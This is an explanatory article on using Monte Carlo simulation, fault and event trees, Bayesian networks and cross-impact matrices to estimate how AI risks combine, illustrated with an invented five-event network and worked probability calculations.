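# Monte Carlo simulation of how AI risks spread and combine

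## What it means to simulate a network of risks

Monte Carlo simulation estimates a quantity by drawing random values for a model's inputs many times and recording the results. Banks and the nuclear industry have long used it to judge how likely large losses and accidents are, and some analysts now apply it to the risks of artificial intelligence. Their models can be risk networks, in which each node is an event and each link sets how one event changes the chance of another. In a small network, commercial rivalry between AI developers might lead to hurried safety tests, then to a flawed product, and then to some harm.

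A run is one pass through the model with one set of random draws. After several thousand runs, the analyst counts how often each harm occurred and how often several failures occurred together. The analyst builds a network to get the second count, since a list would be enough for the probability of each failure on its own.

### Risk as a set of scenarios

The usual starting point is a definition by two American risk analysts. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, described a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each thing that can go wrong is a scenario s, and the analyst attaches to it a probability p and a measure of damage x. The risk is the complete set of these triplets:

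R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Kaplan and Garrick thought the shorter formula many people prefer, probability times consequence, was misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of a single death both come to one expected death, yet few governments would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick therefore kept probability and consequence separate. Ordering the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting from the worst, gives a curve that shows the probability of suffering at least each level of damage. An average discards the shape of that curve, including the probabilities of catastrophes at its far end.

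They also separated risk from hazard, the source of danger. The ocean is the same hazard for a rowboat and a liner, but crossing it is much riskier in the rowboat. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, make the same distinction for AI. A score on a test of what an AI system can do measures hazard, and it is one of the inputs to a risk model. To estimate the risk, the analyst also needs to know who might misuse the system, what they might target, and what steps would lead to harm.

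The scenarios on the 1981 paper's list must be mutually exclusive, so that no event appears under two headings, a condition given only in a footnote. An ordinary list of risks breaks this condition. It may list "testing fails" and "emergency response fails" separately, each with a probability, although both can happen in the same year. Suppose each has a probability of 20%. They never coincide if one rules out the other, coincide 4% of the time if they are independent (20% of 20%), and coincide 20% of the time if one always brings the other. The probability of a harm that requires both could therefore be anywhere from zero to 20% without changing any figure on the list.

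Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook how the probabilities of different events depend on one another. The same difficulty arises with the capabilities of a single system. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that one capability may pose little concern alone but much more in combination with another.

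### Estimating by random draws

Calculating exactly how often a game of solitaire can be won would mean following every possible order of the cards, and there are far too many. A person can instead estimate the answer by shuffling and playing a few hundred games, then dividing the wins by the number of games. The estimate tends to improve with more games. Monte Carlo simulation uses the same procedure, but a computer generates the random cases and counts the results.

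To simulate a risk model, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each event, with every value in that range equally likely. An event with probability 0.3 occurs in a given run if its number falls below 0.3, because three tenths of the range lies below that value. If an event has causes in the model, the computer settles those first, looks up the event's probability given what has already happened in the run, and only then draws its number. At the end, it records which events occurred and starts a new run from scratch.

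According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a game of solitaire helped give the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam the idea for the Monte Carlo method in 1946. John von Neumann, Robert Richtmyer and Nicholas Metropolis then developed it to calculate how neutrons would travel in a hydrogen bomb. Metropolis wrote in Los Alamos Science (1987) that the first electronic computer helped revive an older technique, statistical sampling, under a new name. The introductory text *The Monte Carlo Method* follows the usual practice of dating the method from 1949, when Metropolis and Ulam published an article with the same title.

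### Chance and parameter uncertainty

A simulation has to handle two kinds of uncertainty. Chance, or aleatory uncertainty, is variation that would remain even if every probability were known exactly. For example, nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin, even though the probability of heads is known exactly. Parameter uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is not knowing the right value of a probability or quantity in the model. With a bent coin, for instance, nobody knows whether heads comes up 40% of the time or 70%. A few thousand tosses would remove almost all of this uncertainty, but the next toss would still be a matter of chance.

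Kaplan and Garrick built this distinction into a second, fuller definition of risk. They used "frequency" for the share of trials in which something happens, which is measurable in principle, and "probability" for a person's degree of confidence. If an analyst does not know a scenario's frequency, she assigns a probability distribution to its possible values. The single damage curve then becomes a family of curves, and she can say, for instance, that she is 90% confident that losses above a certain size occur at most once in a thousand trials.

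A simulation can separate uncertainty about parameters from chance in events by drawing them in two layers. The analyst first draws a value for each uncertain parameter from its range, then holds those values fixed while drawing which events occur, and repeats both steps with new values. Keeping the layers separate matters because more runs only make the simulation more accurate in working out the consequences of its inputs, and cannot narrow a range that is wide for lack of evidence.

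Touzet and colleagues judge the uncertainty about advanced AI to be largely epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. Historical data are scarce, and outside researchers often lack access to the models. Even developers have no complete blueprint of their systems, because training sets the inner workings automatically.

### What the reactor engineers did with it

Nuclear engineers faced a similar shortage of evidence in the early 1970s. About fifty commercial reactors were running in the United States, and none had yet had an accident that released a significant amount of radioactivity, so engineers could not estimate the risk by counting past accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated it by breaking possible accidents down into failures of parts for which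 some records existed. The commission regards the study as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, which examines both the probability of an accident and its possible consequences.

The part of the study that carries over to AI is its treatment of inputs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) gives ranges for failure rates where an ordinary reliability calculation would use a single best value. For a diesel engine that fails to start on demand, the range runs from one time in a hundred to one in ten. The analysts meant each range to have a 90% probability of containing the true value, and most ranges spanned a factor of ten to a hundred. They used ranges because parts differ from plant to plant and because the data were poor, so a single range covered both real variation and ignorance.

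When the inputs are ranges, analysts have to calculate the range they imply for the likelihood of an accident. Martz, Beckman and colleagues (1983), in *A Comparison of Methods for Uncertainty Analysis*, tried several methods on models of safety systems at a plant in Arkansas and found Monte Carlo simulation generally the best, particularly for large models. A later Nuclear Regulatory Commission analysis of the Surry plant repeated its calculations 200 times, with different values for the important parameters each time.

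Critics attacked the 1975 study strongly, and they were partly right. The study estimated a one in five billion chance per year that a reactor accident would kill a given person living near a plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concedes in its history of the episode that the study's summary presented such low probabilities with more confidence than the limited data justified.

Another complaint was that a finite list of scenarios cannot cover the infinite ways to fail, so the danger lies in whatever the analysts did not think of. Kaplan and Garrick replied that analysts can add a category for "other" scenarios and give it a probability like the rest, using the evidence that nothing in the category has happened so far. They added that every alternative to nuclear power has unlisted scenarios too. The reply is reasonable, but how strong it is depends on the length of the record. A few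 years of experience with AI systems that change every few months is much weaker evidence against unforeseen accidents than decades of operation at many similar nuclear plants.

### An example network

An invented network of five events will serve as the example from here on. All its numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy, and none is an estimate of anything real.

| Event | Probability |
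|---|---|
| A: intense competition among developers | 0.5 |
| B: safety testing cut short | 0.7 if A occurs, 0.1 if not |
| C: a serious flaw reaches deployment | 0.4 if B occurs, 0.05 if not |
| D: emergency response fails | 0.5 if A occurs, 0.1 if not |
| H: severe harm | occurs when C and D both occur, and only then |

The entries for B, C and D are conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of an event given that another has or has not happened. Competition affects the outcome in two ways. It makes developers cut tests short, which lets flaws through, and it weakens the emergency response, perhaps because rivals are slow to share information.

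A run draws one random number each for A, B, C and D, for example 0.31, 0.62, 0.27 and 0.44. The first is below 0.5, so competition is intense. That sets the probability of B at 0.7, and 0.62 is below it, so the developers cut testing short. C now has probability 0.4, and its draw is 0.27, so a flaw reaches deployment. D has probability 0.5 because A occurred, and its draw is 0.44, so the emergency response fails. C and D have both happened, so the run ends in severe harm.

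In the second run, the first number is 0.83 and the other three are unchanged. (A computer would draw four new numbers, but repeating three makes the runs easier to compare.) Since 0.83 is above 0.5, competition is not intense. This lowers the probability of B to 0.1, so a draw of 0.62 leaves testing intact. With full testing, the probability of C is 0.05, so 0.27 no longer produces a flaw. D has a probability of 0.1, and its draw of 0.44 is above that, so nothing goes wrong in this run. Changing only the first number removed both of the failures that harm requires.

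A computer would repeat this thousands of times and count. The example is small enough to work out exactly as well, which gives a simulation something to be checked against. Begin with marginal probabilities, meaning the overall probability of each event, whatever else happens. Competition is intense in half of all cases, so

P(B) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40

P(C) = 0.40 × 0.4 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.19

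P(D) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

In this network, a deployed flaw and a failed response are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities does not give the correct probability of severe harm. An analyst who had only a list of risks would see a 19% risk of a deployed flaw and a 30% risk of a failed response, and multiplying them would give 0.19 × 0.30 = 0.057, or 5.7%.

The right calculation takes the cases with and without intense competition separately. With it, the probability of a flaw is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.295 and the probability of a failed response is 0.5. Without it, they are 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.085 and 0.1. Within each case one may multiply, because A is the only thing that connects the two failures and it is now fixed:

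P(H) = 0.5 × (0.295 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.085 × 0.1) = 0.078

The network gives a 7.8% probability of severe harm, more than a third above the figure from the list. In 10,000 runs, the expected number of cases is about 780, compared with 570 under the list. The extra 2.1 percentage points arise because A is a common cause, a condition that makes several failures likely at the same time. A deployed flaw is also evidence of intense competition, which was present in 78% of the cases with a flaw, against 50% overall. As a result, the emergency response fails in 41% of the cases with a flaw. The list uses the average failure rate of 30%, which is too low for the cases in which the response is needed.

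Sorting the runs into mutually exclusive scenarios, as the 1981 definition requires, brings out a further effect.

| Scenario | If C and D were independent | In the network |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw and failed response (severe harm) | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| Flaw only | 13.3% | 11.2% |
| Failed response only | 24.3% | 22.2% |
| Neither | 56.7% | 58.8% |

Each failure has the same frequency in both columns, but in the network the two failures occur together more often. As a result, more runs also have neither failure. A record in which most years have no failures is therefore compatible with a higher risk of the worst outcome.

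So far, chance is the only source of uncertainty in the example, because all its probabilities are fixed. Suppose instead that nobody knew how strongly competition affects testing, and that the probability of B given A might be anything from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of severe harm would then be between 6.05% and 9.55%. A million runs at the value 0.7 would still return a figure very close to 7.8%, which would not show this uncertainty. In this case the range is wider than the gap between the list and the network, though even its lower end is above 5.7%.

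Published applications to AI are recent. In 2025, Murray and colleagues still described quantitative AI risk modelling as "in its infancy".

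## Building the network from events, links and rules

To build a network, an analyst has to decide which events to include, which of them affect one another, and how several causes combine into one effect. The standard methods that safety engineers and forecasters use to record these decisions differ mainly in how much dependence between events they can represent.

### Fault trees and event trees

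To build a fault tree, an analyst starts from one unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Logical rules called gates join these failures. An AND gate requires every event below it to occur, while an OR gate requires at least one. In the example network, severe harm is the top event, and an AND gate below it joins a deployed flaw (C) to a failed emergency response (D).

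The analyst supplies a probability for each failure at the bottom of the tree and obtains the probability of the top event. If the inputs to a gate are independent, the arithmetic is short:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × …

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

The OR rule gives one minus the probability that none of the events happens. Both AND and OR assume that the events are independent. The flaw and the failed response in the example network are not, so AND gives 5.7% when the correct probability is 7.8%, and OR gives 43.3% when it is 41.2%.

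A fault tree also shows the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures sufficient for the top event. The only one in the example is C and D together. If theft of the AI system could cause the same harm by itself, theft would be a second minimal cut set. Touzet and colleagues suggest prioritizing these sets when deciding what to quantify and guard against.

Mistakes in grouping the gates can matter more than mistakes in the probabilities. Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its branches are convincing synthetic media AND a failure of human oversight to detect them, OR targeted delivery to persuadable voters, OR amplification by recommendation algorithms. Read literally, the tree means that targeted delivery could destabilise an election without any convincing synthetic media. A more plausible tree would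 require convincing synthetic media, failed oversight and at least one of the two means of distribution. If each of the four events had an independent probability of 50%, the probability of the top event would be 81% in the literal tree and 19% in the more plausible one.

Some events are exclusive alternatives, and neither gate models them correctly. Suppose an attacker enters a company's network by exactly one of three routes, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The computer should choose the route with a single random draw between 0 and 1, where a value below 0.5 means the first route, 0.5 to 0.8 the second, and anything higher the third. Three separate draws would give the attacker no route in 28% of runs and more than one route in 25%. The probabilities of exclusive alternatives add up, so the attacker uses one of the first two routes 80% of the time, whereas an OR gate with independent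 inputs would give 65%.

An event tree runs in the opposite direction, from an initiating event to its possible consequences. Each step usually splits into yes and no. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a developer releases a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. The paths end in outcomes that range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

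Each branch's probability is conditional on the path leading to it, so an event tree can represent some of the dependence that simple gates miss. In the example network, two paths lead from intense competition to severe harm. In the first, developers cut testing short and release a flaw, and the response fails, with probability 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14. In the second, developers test fully but still release a flaw, and the response fails, with probability 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0075. The paths are mutually exclusive, so the analyst can add their probabilities to get 14.75%.

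The tree produces a list of scenarios in the form Kaplan and Garrick wanted, but it covers only one starting point and grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no steps can produce 1,024 paths, and the analyst may have to repeat the same judgement on many of them.

Engineers often combine the two forms, using an event tree for the sequence of an accident and fault trees to work out how likely each safety system is to fail. A bow-tie diagram shows both, with the fault tree on the left, the event tree on the right, and a single critical event between them. It also marks the barriers on each side. In Touzet and colleagues' example, the critical event is that people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. Limits on the agent's computing power are a barrier on the left, where they might prevent the loss of control, and internationally coordinated shutdown procedures are a barrier on the right, where they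 might limit the damage.

A bow-tie diagram shows the barriers clearly but makes it easy to overlook anything that weakens them on both sides. If the deployed flaw is the knot in the example network, shortened testing belongs on the left, the failed response on the right, and competition on both. An analyst who works out each side separately and multiplies the results will miss this shared influence and get 5.7% again.

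Trees also work only if someone can list the parts of the system and the ways they fail. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a modern AI system with a power grid. An engineer can divide a grid into generators, transformers and breakers, find a failure rate for each, and combine the rates. Neural networks cannot be divided into components in this way, and a capable system may fail in ways that nobody included in the tree.

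Wisakanto and colleagues nevertheless use both event trees to reason forwards from what a system can do and fault trees to reason backwards from a harm, because each direction may reveal pathways the other missed.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a risk network without loops in which each event has a probability for every combination of its direct causes, which are known as its parents. The example network is a Bayesian network. To find the probability of a complete outcome, the analyst takes one probability from each event's table and multiplies them:

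P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × P(X₂ | parents of X₂) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The vertical bar means "given". For the example network, this becomes

P(A, B, C, D, H) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B) × P(D | A) × P(H | C, D)

The probability that all five events occur is therefore 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.07.

Five yes-or-no events have 32 possible combinations of outcomes. Without a network, the analyst would have to supply 31 probabilities, and the last would follow because all 32 must add up to one. With the example network, the analyst supplies only seven, plus the rule that harm requires both C and D.

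The network needs fewer probabilities because it leaves out some links. It has no link from competition (A) to a deployed flaw (C), which assumes that once we know whether developers cut testing short, competition makes no further difference to the probability of a flaw. That assumption could be false. If competition also made developers rush their code, flaws would be more common under competition even after full testing. The network would then need a link from A to C, and the table for C would grow from two probabilities to four.

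An analyst can also reason from effects back to causes. If severe harm has occurred in the example network, the probability that competition was intense rises from 50% to 95%. If an inspector confirms that developers completed their safety testing, the probability of severe harm falls from 7.8% to 1%. This is because flaws are rarer after full testing, and because full testing is evidence that competition is not intense, which lowers the probability of a failed response from 30% to 20%.

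This flexibility requires large tables. An event with k yes-or-no causes needs 2ᵏ probabilities, one for each combination of causes. With five causes, an expert would have to judge 32 situations, such as "the first, third and fourth causes are present but the second and fifth are not". Few people have useful opinions about all 32, and there are rarely enough data to estimate the probabilities.

The noisy-OR rule is a common shortcut. It assumes that each cause, when present, has its own independent chance of producing the event:

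P(event | causes present) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

The multiplication covers only the causes that are present. Suppose a flaw has five possible causes, which on their own would produce it with probabilities of 30%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 5%. If only the first two are present, the probability of a flaw is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. If all five are present, it is 57%. The expert supplies five numbers, and the rule fills in all 32 entries. Analysts often add a sixth number, the leak, which is the probability that the event happens without any of the listed causes. In the example network, the 5% probability of a flaw after full testing is a leak.

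The noisy-OR shortcut fails when causes matter mainly in combination. In the example network, neither a flaw nor a failed response causes severe harm alone, so under noisy-OR each would have a zero probability of causing it. The calculated probability of severe harm would then be zero even when both had happened.

This is a serious limitation for AI, where some of the most worrying cases depend on a combination of factors. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a system with advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer network. Together these could allow sophisticated attack planning that would be impossible if any one were missing. An AND rule or a full table of eight probabilities can represent that case, but noisy-OR cannot.

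### Cross-impact matrices

In a Bayesian network, the analyst must decide which way each influence runs, and two events cannot influence each other because loops are not allowed. Cross-impact analysis allows loops. The analyst lists every event along both the side and the top of a table, and enters in each cell how much one event would raise or lower the probability of another, for instance on a scale from −10 to +10. Ten events require ten initial probabilities and ninety impacts.

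Gordon and Hayward described a computer version of the method in 1968. According to the Millennium Project's *Cross-Impact Method*, a chapter in a handbook of futures research, the first programs closely followed a game called Future. The procedure is as follows:

1. Pick one of the undecided events at random.
2. Decide whether it happens by drawing a random number against its current probability.
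3. Adjust the odds of the remaining events according to the table.
4. Repeat until every event is decided, which completes one run.
5. Restore the initial probabilities and start again, many times over.

The simulation produces a new frequency for each event and counts how often events occurred together. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a flaw with a probability of 19% has odds of 0.235. If shortened testing multiplies those odds by 2.84, they rise to 0.667, a probability of 40%. Working in odds keeps every adjusted probability between zero and one.

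Critics objected that the results can depend on the order in which the computer simulates the events. Suppose the analyst gives shortened testing (B) an initial probability of 40% and a deployed flaw (C) one of 19%, and enters only one impact, that B raises the probability of C to 40%. If the computer simulates C first, a flaw occurs in 19% of runs. If it simulates B first, a flaw occurs in 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.19 = 27.4% of runs. A random order gives an average of 23.2%, which nobody supplied and which has no clear meaning.

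The order matters here because the inputs contradict each other. For any two events E and F, the probabilities have to satisfy

P(E) = P(F) × P(E | F) + P(not F) × P(E | not F)

This coherence rule says that the overall probability of an event is an average of its probabilities with and without some other event, weighted by how likely that other event is. For the flaw and the shortened testing, it gives

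0.19 = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × P(C | not B)

Once an analyst has stated the other three numbers, P(C | not B) must be 0.05, the figure in the example network. It was therefore a mistake to leave the probability of a flaw at 19% after full testing, as in the cross-impact table.

Some sets of answers cannot be made coherent. If an expert said that shortened testing raises the probability of a flaw to 60%, while keeping the overall probabilities of 40% for shortened testing and 19% for a flaw, the probability of a flaw after full testing would have to be negative. The highest coherent answer is 47.5%. The rule also fixes the impact in the other direction. If shortened testing raises the probability of a flaw to 40%, a flaw must raise the probability that testing was cut short from 40% to 84%. Experts who fill in the two cells separately are unlikely to give consistent figures.

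Later versions of the method check the answers against this rule before any run, and experts are asked to revise the impossible ones. Once the inputs for two events are coherent, including how the absence of one event affects the other, their order no longer affects the results. In the case above, B and C then occur together in 16% of runs whichever comes first.

With three or more events, checking every pair is not enough. In the example network, competition raises the probability of a flaw from 19% to 29.5%, and shortened testing raises it from 19% to 40%. Both figures are coherent, so both could go into the table. But if both events have occurred, a program that multiplies the odds once for each event will count the same influence twice and give a flaw a probability of 54%. The correct probability is still 40%, because competition leads to flaws only through shortened testing.

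A more thorough repair replaces the step-by-step adjustment with a search for a complete set of outcome probabilities as close as possible to what the experts said. This removes the dependence on order, but n events have 2ⁿ outcomes, and many different sets can fit the same pairwise answers, so the analyst needs a further rule for choosing among them. Another repair is to decide events in the order in which they would happen. That brings the method close to a Bayesian network and gives up some of the freedom that made it attractive. (Influences that run both ways can also be spread over several time steps, which belongs with the treatment of cascades.)

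### Which form AI researchers recommend

Recent work on AI risk mostly favours Bayesian networks for numerical estimates, but still uses fault or event trees to find the pathways to harm. Touzet and colleagues recommend first using these trees to map how a hazard could lead to harm, then using the map as the structure of a model that can handle dependence. They recommend this because researchers have tended to do the two jobs separately, so detailed scenarios have no numbers attached and numerical estimates rest on whatever happened to be measurable. They also warn that the links in a Bayesian network are strong assumptions that are hard to validate fully.

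Several AI companies have published thresholds at which a model's capacity for cyberattack would call for stronger safeguards. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object that many of these thresholds depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant" and treat danger as a yes-or-no matter. They propose breaking each threshold into measurable variables and connecting these in a Bayesian network, which analysts would update as new test results and attack reports arrived.

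Their example is a sketched network for phishing, which includes the quality of AI-written language and the strength of email filters and ends with whether an employee opens a malicious message. The network is only an illustration, with no calculated result, but the evidence they collect shows why the links would matter. In one experiment they cite, 54% of recipients clicked in response to fully automated phishing messages, about the same as for messages by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model used as a detector caught 97.25% of phishing messages.

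Multiplying the 2.75% of messages that escape detection by the 54% click rate gives a success rate of about 1.5%, assuming that the messages that escape detection are no more persuasive than the rest. If well-written messages are more likely both to escape detection and to get clicked, the true figure is higher. A Bayesian network can represent this with links from message quality to both detection and clicking, provided someone can estimate the extra probabilities.

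The proposal's weak point is getting those estimates. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning AI evaluation results into probabilities, and that data on AI-enabled attacks are often unavailable. They point to ecology, shipping and the chemical industry, where analysts have used Bayesian networks with few data. These precedents show that such models can be built, but ships and chemical plants change more slowly than AI systems. The tables would also become large. One variable in the phishing example, the increase in attack volume, has four states. If such a variable had five causes with four states each, its table would need 1,024 rows.

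Their case against the alternatives is less convincing. They fairly criticise fault trees as too static for systems that keep changing, but a Bayesian network is equally static until someone revises its structure. They also say that Monte Carlo simulation typically needs established historical data to define its distributions, whereas Touzet and colleagues recommend it when data are scarce, with expert judgement supplying the distributions. The comparison is also misplaced. A Bayesian network describes how events depend on one another, and Monte Carlo simulation is a way to calculate with such a description, so an analyst can use both. The shortage of evidence will affect the probabilities in either case.

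Wisakanto and colleagues give more weight to breadth. They want assessors to cover many possible harms, even if each gets less detail, and to estimate likelihood in broad bands such as orders of magnitude. They reserve Bayesian networks for clusters of pathways that depend on one another. Their method for finding hazards deliberately allows categories to overlap, so a harm missed under one heading may turn up under another. This is sensible when drawing up a list, but an analyst who then added the probabilities would count some harms twice. The analyst has to remove the overlaps, or represent them as links, before turning the list into a network.

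None of these forms suits every risk equally well. Murray and colleagues, who also start from event sequences, do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build through cascading effects over time, such as labour market disruption.

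## Running the simulation and deciding how many runs are enough

Once every event in a Bayesian network has its table of probabilities, a short procedure is enough to simulate it. Henrion (1986), in *Propagating Uncertainty in Bayesian Networks by Probabilistic Logic Sampling*, introduced it because exact methods had trouble with networks in which more than one path joins two events. Some methods could not handle such networks at all, and the computing time for others could grow exponentially. The example network is already of this kind, since competition leads to severe harm both through the flaw and through the failed response. The procedure is the one behind the two runs worked through earlier:

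1. Put the events in an order in which every cause comes before its effects, such as A, B, C, D, H in the example network.
2. Draw the events in that order, first those without causes and then each of the others given its direct causes, and record which occurred.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are N runs, and divide the number of runs with severe harm by N.

Each run needs at most one random draw per event. A hundred yes-or-no events have more than 10³⁰ possible combinations of outcomes, but a run needs at most a hundred draws.

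The analyst can also use the saved runs to study causes. To find how often competition was intense when severe harm occurred, the analyst keeps only the runs with severe harm. That leaves about 780 of 10,000 runs in the example network, and far fewer when the observed event is rare. *Temporal Reasoning with Probabilities* (2013) notes that when a simulation draws causes before effects, it may take many runs to get one that agrees with the evidence.

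### Sampling error

Another 10,000 runs with new random numbers would give a slightly different share of harms. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

Here p is the probability of the event and N is the number of runs. The analyst does not know p, so she uses the share of simulated runs in which the event occurred. For severe harm in the example network, 10,000 runs give a standard error of √(0.078 × 0.922 / 10,000) = 0.0027, or 0.27 percentage points. About 95% of such simulations would give an estimate within two standard errors of the exact answer, between roughly 7.3% and 8.3%.

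| Runs | Expected cases of severe harm | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 78 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 780 | 0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 78,000 | 0.027 |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. The number needed depends on the size of the difference the analyst wants to detect. The network's 7.8% is 2.1 percentage points above the 5.7% that comes from treating the two failures as independent. About one in five 100-run simulations would give an estimate below 5.7%, so the analyst could easily miss the effect of the shared cause. With 10,000 runs, the gap is nearly eight standard errors.

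Figures based on only some of the runs are less precise. Only about 1,900 of the 10,000 runs have a flaw. The emergency response fails in 41% of those runs, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) recommends always using more runs than seem necessary. Analysts should also repeat the simulation with separate sequences of random numbers and record the seed, the starting number from which the computer generates each sequence, so that others can reproduce the result. They should check that both the average and the extreme results have settled, because the extremes may take longer.

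More runs reduce only the sampling error. If an analyst wrongly simulated the flaw and the failed response as independent, a million runs would still give an estimate of 5.7%, with a standard error of only 0.023 percentage points.

### Two layers of draws

When the probabilities are uncertain, the simulation runs one loop inside another. The outer loop draws a value for each uncertain probability. The inner loop simulates the events many times with those values, or calculates the probability of harm exactly if the network is small enough. Each pass through the outer loop gives one value for the probability of harm.

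Suppose again that the probability of shortened testing under intense competition could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, with every value equally likely. If b stands for that probability, then

P(H) = 0.01675 + 0.0875b

Running the outer loop a thousand times would give a thousand values of P(H), spread fairly evenly between 6.05% and 9.55%. They would average about 7.8%, and nine tenths of them would lie between about 6.2% and 9.4%.

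Now suppose the analyst merges the loops by drawing a new b along with the events in every run. Each run ends in harm or no harm, and the share with harm is again about 7.8%, with a standard error of 0.27 percentage points. She gets the right average but cannot tell from the output that the true probability might be 6% or 9.5%. A reader could easily mistake the sampling range of 7.3% to 8.3% for the whole uncertainty.

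Merging can also distort the answer when the same unknown value applies several times. Suppose the yearly probability of an accident is either 1% or 19%, with equal chance, and stays the same every year. The probability of at least one accident in ten years is then 9.6% if the value is low and 87.8% if it is high, which averages 49%. If the simulation draws the value afresh every year, it gives 65% instead, because the probability in each year averages 10%.

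When the loops are kept apart, too few runs in the inner loop make parameter uncertainty look larger than it is. In the example network, uncertainty about b gives P(H) a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point. With only 1,000 runs in the inner loop, sampling error raises the standard deviation of the recorded values to about 1.3 points.

Replacing the inner loop with an exact calculation avoids the problem, and Murray and colleagues do this in their method for AI risk. They draw a value for every uncertain quantity, evaluate the network without further randomness, and repeat. They left out random simulation of events to keep the method simple, so all the variation in their results comes from uncertainty about the inputs.

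This limits the claims their results can support. Suppose an attack that costs $10 billion has a probability of exactly 10% a year. The expected annual damage is then $1 billion, with no uncertainty, yet nine years in ten pass without any damage. The method can support the kind of claim Murray and colleagues describe in their introduction, that we can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. In their abstract, they also promise a probability that annual damage will exceed a given amount, but to calculate that, an analyst would have to add the variation in outcomes from year to year.

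The choice of method can change the estimated risk considerably. In *Two-Dimensional Monte Carlo Simulation and Beyond*, Simon (1999) applied four methods to the same data from a polluted site in the United States: a simulation with a single layer, two versions with two layers, and a method that follows individual exposures. The estimates of high-end risk ranged from 2 in 10,000 to 3.3 in 1,000, a factor of more than sixteen. The lowest estimate came from the fourth method, which also allowed the contamination to change over time, so the layering does not explain the whole range.

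### When simulation is unnecessary

An analyst who wants only the average risk in the example network does not need simulation, even if all seven probabilities are uncertain. The formula for P(H) never multiplies a probability by itself, so it is linear in each one when the others are fixed. If the uncertain probabilities are also independent of each other, the average P(H) equals the P(H) calculated from the average probabilities. The analyst can put the seven averages into the formula and get 7.8% by hand.

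The shortcut doesn't show the spread, which a decision may depend on. Suppose a developer has agreed to delay a release if the probability of severe harm exceeds 9%. At the average inputs, the probability is 7.8%, which is below the limit. But when b is drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 0.9, P(H) exceeds 9% in 16% of the draws. With several uncertain inputs, simulation is usually the easiest way to find that share.

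Dependence between the inputs can change even the average. Suppose b is either 0.5 or 0.9, and the probability that the response fails under competition is either 0.3 or 0.7. If the two high values always occur together, and so do the two low values, the average P(H) is 8.5% instead of 7.8%. Simulation is also useful when a few very large losses dominate the total, and when a network is too large or too heavily linked to calculate exactly.

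EPA considers simulation unnecessary when a simple calculation known to overstate the risk gives a result clearly below the level of concern. It recommends starting with a simple model and adding detail only where that could improve the decision.

### Rare events

Severe harm occurs in about one run in thirteen in the example network, so a computer soon collects enough cases. If an event has a probability of 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 runs contain one case on average, and 37% of such simulations contain none. For rare events, the standard error as a fraction of p is about

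1 / √(pN)

which is one divided by the square root of the expected number of cases. Reducing it to 10% takes a hundred cases, and therefore about a million runs. That is quick for five events, but much slower if the analyst has to repeat it for every pass through an outer loop.

If an event never occurs in a simulation, that is only weak evidence that it cannot happen. When an event occurs in none of N runs, the analyst can say with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3/N. After 10,000 runs without the event, that limit is 3 in 10,000, which is three times the true probability in this example.

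Importance sampling makes the rare event common in the simulation and then corrects for this. The computer draws events with altered probabilities and gives each run a weight:

weight = true probability of the run / probability of the run under the altered draws

Suppose a harm occurs only when two independent failures both happen. Each has a probability of 1%, so the harm has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The analyst raises both failure probabilities to 50% for the simulation. Both failures then occur in about a quarter of the runs, and each of those runs gets a weight of (0.01/0.5)² = 0.0004. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs. On average this is 0.25 × 0.0004 = 0.0001, the correct answer. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 300 runs this way, instead of a million.

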